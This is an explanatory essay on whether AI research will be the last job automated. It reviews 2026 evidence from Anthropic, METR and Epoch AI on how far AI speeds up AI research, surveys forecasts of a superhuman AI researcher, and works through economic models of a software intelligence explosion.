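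Aschenbrenner's version requires the least of the first machine, so it depends most on what follows. PASTA by definition includes the research that would produce better robots and medicines. An automated AI researcher, like a seed AI, may be good at little else, so its successors would have to do that research and obtain the laboratories, data and factories it requires.

"Need" is also ambiguous. If machines took over AI design tomorrow, hospitals would still need nurses until somebody had designed, built and installed machines to replace them. At most, humans would have no more inventing to do. Good's phrase mentions only inventions, but the version about jobs suggests that other work stops being necessary at the same moment, which no one has shown.

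### The same economy in two orders

A simple calculation shows why the order matters. Imagine an economy with 100 occupations, one of which is AI research. Human researchers can automate two occupations a year, so they would need 50 years to automate them all. Once machines take over AI research, they automate the remaining occupations at a rate of ten a year.

If AI research is automated first, that happens after six months, leaving 99 occupations. Humans would have needed another 49.5 years to automate these, but the machines need 9.9, so the whole transition takes a little over ten years. A trainee who expected to retire before a machine could do the job may lose it in mid-career, and governments have about a fifth of the time they expected to prepare. The decisions that set the pace come at the start, when nearly everyone still has a job and daily life shows little sign of change.

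If AI research is automated last, this happens in year 50, when no other work is left to automate. The claim that all other work can follow once AI can design AI is then true but trivial. Society has also had five decades and 99 earlier cases from which to learn how to cope. The argument predicts nothing about jobs that people have not already seen, but it is still relevant to safety, because machines that improve themselves could go on to exceed human abilities by a wide margin.

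More generally, if AI research is the *k*th occupation to fall and machines then work *s* times as fast as humans did, the number of years saved is

(100 − *k*)/2 × (1 − 1/*s*)

With *s* at 5, the saving is 39.6 years if AI research is automated first, 20 years if fiftieth, and nothing if last. Even infinitely fast machines could save at most (100 − *k*)/2 years. The two most common reasons for calling AI design "the last job" therefore conflict, because the harder it is to automate compared with other work, the later it is automated and the less work remains for it to help automate.

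Automating AI research early is not enough to make the argument urgent, because if *s* is 1, the saving is zero whatever order jobs are automated in. The LessWrong post describes a similar situation, where AI research is automated first but other jobs must wait for data that arrives slowly. The value of *s* would also vary by occupation, and would probably be higher for translation than for plumbing.

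Forecasters disagree even about how much AI progress would speed up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 per cent and skilled general forecasters gave 8 per cent. Estimates rose to 18 per cent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Even if AI progress became three times faster, dentists and electricians would not necessarily lose their jobs three times sooner.

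### The jobs that people might keep

Some writers use "the last job" to mean work other than designing AI. Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar, in Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, say it will be that of the "human feedback provider", who helps AI understand exactly what people want and when. They imagine AI working out how much salt belongs in each mouthful of a meal, which it could learn only by experimenting on people. They think this job will outlast all others because a computer that understood people completely could do anything people can do.

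Tuncdogan and Acar also consider whether people will always have work improving computers. No computer can solve certain problems in general, such as predicting whether any given program will eventually stop, and one might hope that humans would be needed there. They reply that if AI ever reached such limits, human thinking probably wouldn't help either. That seems right, but it only shows that AI design isn't permanently protected from automation, not that the job of giving feedback will last longer.

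Their main argument has a gap, because a system could understand what people want without being able to provide it. It might predict perfectly that a customer wants the boiler mended by six o'clock but have no way of mending it, in which case the plumber's job would outlast the feedback provider's. Machines might instead mend boilers, drive trucks and design chips while still misjudging what their owners want. People would then keep giving feedback, but perhaps not as a job. Customers already tell companies what they want by buying, complaining and cancelling, without being paid for it.

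Tuncdogan and Acar compare AI's need for feedback to the way Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, needed Garry Kasparov to test it. The chess example is weak, because AlphaZero later trained without human opponents, using the rules of chess to determine who had won. But no such rule determines whether a person's life is going well, and people's wishes keep changing, so AI may still need people to tell it what they want.

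In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divided software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody can take responsibility for. AI is compressing the coding, which he put at perhaps a third of the work to begin with, while the other two parts are if anything expanding. He expects the same in AI research, with machines doing more of the building and people doing more of the evaluating. He compares this to ships, where engines replaced rowers and the crew moved to specialised jobs in steering and navigation.

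Narayanan points out that machine translation was close to human quality almost a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed fairly stable. This is good evidence that people can keep a job after machines can do much of it. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because translators, like software engineers, still do things that the machines do not. If AI could also make the decisions and deliver the work, the translators' history would give us little reason to expect people to keep these jobs.

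It is therefore crucial whether evaluation will be hard to automate. Narayanan thinks it will be, because AI does much better at tasks with checkable answers, and good judgement has no set answers to check against. But some judgements can be checked later, such as which research ideas will work, and Chan and colleagues report that AI systems already predict this better than experts in some situations. A system that can do this takes over part of a senior researcher's work in deciding what to try.

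Predicting which idea will work is still different from deciding which results are worth having. Here, Narayanan's reasons for people to keep certain jobs would apply even if machines could do them well. He calls automated peer review a trap because researchers who adopted it would give AI control over the direction of their field. He also thinks that a world in which AI owns and runs companies would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI were well aligned, meaning that it did what people wanted.

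This makes steering a more durable candidate for the last job than feedback, which people supply only because the machine lacks information. But steering is less secure in one respect, because people can give it away. Narayanan says the future he wants is not guaranteed and will take policy and politics.

Designing AI also includes deciding what kind of AI to build. Coding and experiments could be among the first work that machines take over, while people still decide what the systems are for long after most other jobs have gone. A company that announces it has automated AI research may have automated only the coding and experiments.

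## How much of AI research AI can now do

Whether a company has automated AI research depends on what the job consists of, which ordinary job descriptions do little to clarify. Economists who study automation usually rely on O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Its nearest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first listed task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and ...". Almost anything an AI researcher does would fit that description.

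*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, proposes a finer list of more than 60 tasks in six categories. The category for running systems includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping customer-facing models reliable. Epoch's staff split up any task whose parts they thought machines might take over at very different times. They took particular care over "taste", the judgement about what is worth trying that researchers need when deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe. They then rated how far current AI automates each task.

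| Rating | What AI contributes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional help with lookups, brainstorming or polishing |
| 2 | Faster work on parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large chunks of the task, under close direction |
| 4 | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

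Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective", and their average could mislead. If AI scored 5 on 55 tasks and 1 on the five that decide which experiments get computing chips, the average would be about 4.7, yet people would still choose the direction of the research. AI may also never need to do some of the tasks, such as writing a memo summarising the main findings, if AI systems share information in other ways.

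Researchers have plenty of evidence about how well AI does the programming, and much less about the decisions at the top of the job.

### Writing and debugging code

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

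Opinions among Anthropic's staff differ, but many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Outside reviewers have been more critical. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge fixes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. All the fixes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected about half of them. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that a benchmark score can be much higher than the share of work a colleague would accept.

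AI has also quickly become better at debugging. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave Claude, where the engineer did not know what the answer would look like, its success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix, which Anthropic estimates would normally take two or three days. The success rate deserves some caution because another copy of Claude decides which sessions succeeded, and engineers choose which problems to hand over.

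METR's time horizons put results like these on a common scale. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about 90 minutes a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed about 12 hours a year after that. The horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR's tasks could then measure. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would grow from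 16 hours to about 160 hours, or a month of human work, in a little over a year. But a model with a 16-hour horizon cannot simply replace an employee for 16 hours, because half its attempts at tasks of that length fail and somebody has to find out which.

The estimates for individual models are also noisy, because long tasks are expensive to write and to time. In the version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The November update added longer tasks. The noise matters more for ranking models than for the overall trend, which has continued through many models.

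### Designing and running experiments

AI can now beat skilled people at parts of experimental work when someone else sets the goal and the measure of success. Before each release, Anthropic gives its new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold, though the comparison does not show how much faster that researcher could make the code in a month.

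Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score runs from a floor, how well the weak supervisor does alone, to a ceiling, how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed and tested hypotheses and shared their findings with one another, recovered 97 per cent. They worked a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week, so part of their advantage came from trying more things. The compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, which a company could easily afford. The more serious limitations are that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and that the agents' result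 did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Judging whether a result from a small model will hold at full size is a large part of a researcher's job.

METR gave a version of Claude Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning task that depended on five key insights. According to a summary page titled *METR*, the model rediscovered four of them, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would have needed several days to a week to find, build and test the same ideas. But Mythos Preview was poor at telling good ideas from bad ones, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

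### Interpreting results and choosing what to pursue

Researchers spend much of their day deciding what to do next after a confusing result. To test how well models make such decisions, Anthropic searched the records of real research sessions from early 2026 and found 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It chose the model's step 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for the best of April 2026.

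Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so a model could score above 50 per cent here and still have worse judgement than the researcher on typical decisions. The comparison between models is fairer, but with 129 cases each percentage is uncertain by about eight points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is unclear.

METR's November tests included tasks with even less of a right answer, and the models did badly on them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, and it requires a sense of what is worth knowing. That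 sense is hard to teach by reinforcement learning because no program can check the answer.

No company has published a comparable test of whether AI can decide what to scale up. The closest thing to evidence comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. They reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers there described "signs of life".

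Anthropic argues that Claude's lack of good research taste may matter less than it seems. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind all current leading models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the kind of work that Claude does well. In Anthropic's view, even if Claude never acquires good taste, each person can steer far more work than before. The argument is sound, but it shows only that research would speed up with people in charge, not that it could continue without them. People would still have to choose among many more possible experiments, with a limited number of chips to run them on.

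### From lines of code to research speed

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 20 on coding and 20 on reading results, talking to colleagues and deciding what to try. AI takes over all the coding, under the researcher's direction, and does it eight times as fast. The coding now takes 2.5 hours and the rest still takes 20, so a week's work takes 22.5 hours. AI writes 100 per cent of the code, but it multiplies the researcher's output by only 40/22.5, or about 1.8. This factor is called the uplift. Even if the coding took no time, the uplift would be only 2.

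This researcher finishes 1.8 times as many projects as before and so produces 1.8 times as much code. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much as before, so they must be putting more code into each project or taking on projects that need more of it. Anthropic gives examples of work that would not have happened otherwise, such as more than 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

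Thomas Kwa used this eightfold increase in code to estimate the uplift in a note for METR (2026). The estimate depends on how much AI speeds up coding and how useful the extra code is. If coding had become vastly faster and extra code were very useful, engineers would have produced more than eight times as much. If neither were true, they would have produced less. So either coding is vastly faster and extra code adds little, or coding is only moderately faster and extra code is very useful.

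For a researcher who originally spent half the week on coding and now produces eight times as much code, the uplift is similar whether or not the researcher moves time away from coding. In the simplest standard model of production, the researcher keeps dividing time equally between coding and everything else, so coding is eight times as fast and the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. If code is a poorer substitute for other work, the researcher spends less time coding. In one such case, coding must be 23 times as fast to explain the same eightfold output, and the uplift is about 2.7. Kwa concluded that the uplift from coding agents alone was plausibly above 2.

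The weak point in these models is the eightfold increase in code. They assume that a line of code written in 2026 is equivalent to one written in 2024, but an agent may use three lines where a person would use one. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. If useful code had actually increased threefold, the simplest version of the model would give an uplift of about 1.7.

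### Asking researchers and timing them

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 staff from its research teams. The median respondent thought that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, was more doubtful. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, with a true fourfold uplift, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and losing it but having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood considered this very unlikely.

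Earlier in the year, Anthropic had used a smaller staff survey to support its conclusion that the risk of its models automating research was very low. In a review published in May 2026, METR found that this survey provided little evidence either way. It criticised the sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was low based on other evidence, but objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

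In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The AI of the time made them 19 per cent slower, and their own estimates of its effect were unreliable. METR repeated the trial with later models and estimated in February 2026 that developers from the original group took 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited developers 4 per cent less (METR, 2026).

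Both later estimates are compatible with no effect, since the ranges run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the first group, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the second. Both probably also understate the speedup, because people who rely heavily on AI are reluctant to join a trial that may forbid it, or to submit the tasks where they would miss it most. METR thinks that the AI of late 2025 probably did speed developers up, but the trial could not determine by how much. The trials also predate the models behind Anthropic's figures for 2026, and involved programmers rather than AI researchers.

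### Whether AI progress has sped up

If AI makes researchers much more productive, AI itself ought to be improving faster. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found that three began rising faster around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those three focus mainly on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and have put most of their effort. The finding doesn't show that AI caused the faster progress in those fields, since a new training method could have the same effect.

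Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of AI progress at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

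The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older models may have been better than their recorded scores, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, much of the acceleration is an artefact of measurement, because the low early scores make the recent improvement look larger than it was.

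In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speedup, though other factors probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Readers have to take much of this on trust because, according to METR, Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to take out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which bear directly on how much of the speedup comes from AI.

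METR took no payment, but it did accept free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked the person's work. METR also admitted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that the conclusion is wrong, but the conclusion rests on the judgement of a small group of people, and outsiders can't examine much of their evidence.

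In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Benzinga (2026) reports that by August Anthropic was less confident in its own assessment, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate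 and no longer captured further gains.

### What doubled progress would imply about researchers

Doubling the overall rate of progress would require a much larger uplift for each researcher. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. For the total to double from two to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before.

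Better algorithms require chips for experiments as well as researchers. If labour and chips matter equally, and growth in the supply of chips has not sped up, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the required uplift at a factor of 4 to 9 when the acceleration began and perhaps 10 by now, because later ideas take more work to find. This is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic staff report informally.

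Cotra stresses that an uplift of 10 is more like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day than giving each one a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way.

The conclusion is sensitive to the starting figure. If METR's estimate of 1.4 replaces 2, the same steps imply that algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast and that the required uplift is only about 3.2. The conclusion also depends on Cotra's simplifying assumption that labour and chips matter equally. The staff's own reports agree with it, but such reports have a poor record, so they support it less than they appear to. Still, even the lower figure would be a large change from early 2025, when METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down.

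The assessment surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and argues that the acceleration is hard to see from outside because companies do not release their strongest models. The scores of unreleased models make it much harder to believe that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, as the public models alone might suggest.

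### Forecasts of full automation

In February 2026, Kwa published a simple eight-parameter model that predicted 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Anthropic uses the phrase to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, which is a far stricter requirement than AI helping to build the next system.

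After METR's assessment, some forecasters moved their dates even earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the team member with the shortest timelines had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 per cent. The team also puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

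They calculate that METR's figures imply that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 was less than 4 per cent. They then estimate in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
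| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI automates each task | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run their full model, keeping only cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, because most rely on Anthropic's data, METR's reading of it, or what Anthropic's staff say about themselves. If the acceleration turned out to be 1.4 rather than 1.9, several of the dates would all move later. The predicted event also falls short of full automation. It is roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without any AI. People and AI together might still do better than AI alone, which would give the company good reason to keep its staff.

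Anthropic describes a possible future in which the trend levels off. More compute and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, or shortages of chips or electricity could hold progress back. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving so far. But some capabilities are much easier to measure than others, and steady improvement in those that are easy to measure is weak evidence about the rest. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of claims about rapid AI progress, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

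The disagreement is therefore largely about research judgement, where the evidence is recent and mixed. Anthropic found that its models had become better at choosing the next step in a research session. METR found that models could not yet design a single evaluation that its staff would want to use. For a superhuman AI researcher to exist in 2027, models would have to close that gap within about a year. The gains on Anthropic's code-speed test rose from threefold to 52-fold in less time than that, though on a task where a computer could check every attempt.

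## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Even if AI takes over all AI research, progress may not keep accelerating. Better software would let the same chips run more automated researchers, who would find improvements faster. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last. Good's argument holds only if the automated workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

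Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy example. A fixed set of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months to write the six, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18. Efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

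Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and the third takes four and a half. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.125, and in theory infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it takes more than twice as much.

### The standard model

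Economists describe the same contest with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

Here A is software quality. If next year's software can match this year's performance with a third of the compute, A has tripled. E is effective research labour, the work of humans and AI together, counted in units of one human researcher. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises.

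The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.7, progress is only about 1.6 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Ord calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect". The exponent β measures the "fishing-out effect", which is how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the workforce never grows, each doubling of software quality takes twice as long as the last.

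Full automation changes this because the workforce now depends on the software. If all the researchers are AI systems on a fixed stock of chips, and new software costs half as much to run, the chips can run twice as many researchers. E is then proportional to A, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the formula and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = k<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

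Whether fully automated progress accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, usually expressed as r = λ/β. This is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, progress continues but its growth rate falls.

Human research lacks this feedback loop because a better chip does not produce more engineers. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. At the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow 100-fold in months or years.

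In this model, software quality eventually passes any level even if r is low, though progress may be slow. In reality, a fixed set of chips can do only so much, so r must eventually fall below 1. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### The jump in labour

Full automation would also increase the workforce abruptly at the start. To estimate by how much, Chan and colleagues count tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing one by the other gives

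10<sup>13</sup> / (5 × 10<sup>5</sup>) = 2 × 10<sup>7</sup>

or 20 million researchers. The number of tokens in a researcher's day could be ten times higher or lower, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which supplied the method, arrived at 7 million workers in October 2025, for the tasks that AI could already do.

These figures assume that OpenAI would use all of this capacity for research and none for its customers, and that an AI that matched an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. Forethought considers a less favourable case, in which the AI must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, about as many researchers as the leading companies already employ, and the jump would come later, as running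 costs fell.

Even a very large workforce might not speed up research in proportion. If labour rose a thousandfold and λ were 0.7, the formula implies that progress would be about 126 times faster. This is hard to believe, and Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) argues that the formula sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. With enough researchers it predicts almost instant progress, although some discoveries have to wait for others. Forethought is more cautious and guesses that software quality, which it thought was doubling about every six months, would double every month or two.

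The jump in research speed from extra labour doesn't depend on r, which only determines whether progress speeds up or slows down afterwards. So METR's finding that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast does not show that r is above 1.

### Two worked examples

Chan and colleagues leave out the jump and ask how quickly progress would accelerate from its present pace. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI, which makes r about 1.39. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long better software alone now takes to double training efficiency.

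Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long. For the pace to rise tenfold, A must double log<sub>2</sub>(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

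If λ is 0.7 and β is 1.0, then r is 0.7. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>−0.3</sup>, or about 0.81, so the next doubling takes about 23 per cent longer.

| Doubling | Months it takes if r is 1.39 | Months it takes if r is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 15.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 23.7 |
| All nine | 17 | 107 |

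After 17 months, software quality is about 500 times higher in the accelerating case and eight times higher in the slowing case, which takes nearly nine years to reach the same level. The last doubling in the accelerating case takes about two weeks, but a large training run can now take three months, a delay the formula ignores.

Progress can be slowing down and still be very fast if it starts at a higher pace. Forethought also uses an r of 0.7, but assumes that the jump in labour has already cut the doubling time to one month. The following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software quality still rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how sharply it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. Forethought sets λ at 1, so β must be about 1.43, and each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the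 last, not 23 per cent.

One weakness of the 17-month figure is that it relies on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The standard model assumes that λ is at most 1, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call higher values unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate either exponent precisely, but hope that their ratio, r, is more reliable. If r stays at 1.39, the pace takes about 23 months to rise tenfold when λ is 1, and about 32 months when λ is 0.7.

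### Where the estimates come from

Estimates of r come from periods when humans did the research. If software quality and the number of researchers both grow at steady rates, the formula implies that r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. Forethought gives a crude example from computing in general. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent. That makes r about 4, though Forethought advises treating this figure with particular caution.

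Ho and Whitfill compared growth in the number of published papers, their proxy for research effort, with existing estimates of how fast software had improved in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied computer chess, among other fields. The most recent estimate, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), divides growth in the efficiency of AI models by growth in the staff of AI companies. Tadepalli focuses on the cost of running a model, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can run, while the other estimates for AI use the cost of training a model.

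| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | 90 or 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

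Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one interval is entirely above it. Chess has the best data, because ratings record how strong the programs were each year, while the AI fields have only an average rate of improvement. Chess is also the only field in the table with a central estimate below 1. Erdil and colleagues consider even the chess evidence weak, because they could not rule out other explanations for the link between research effort and progress. They add that simply dividing one growth rate by the other probably overestimates r substantially for chess. A 2025 report on AI safety, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, draws on their work and calls the evidence inconclusive.

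Research productivity can fall sharply while r stays above 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), a well-known economic study that seems to support the sceptics, found sharp falls in every area it examined. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This shows that β is above zero, but r for chips was still about 5, because density doubled about 20 times over that period while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times. Forethought cites similar estimates of 7 for computer hardware and 5 for the chips used in AI.

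Other technologies have much lower returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the economy as a whole, so r is about 0.31. These values are so far apart that we can't infer much about AI software from chips or the wider economy.

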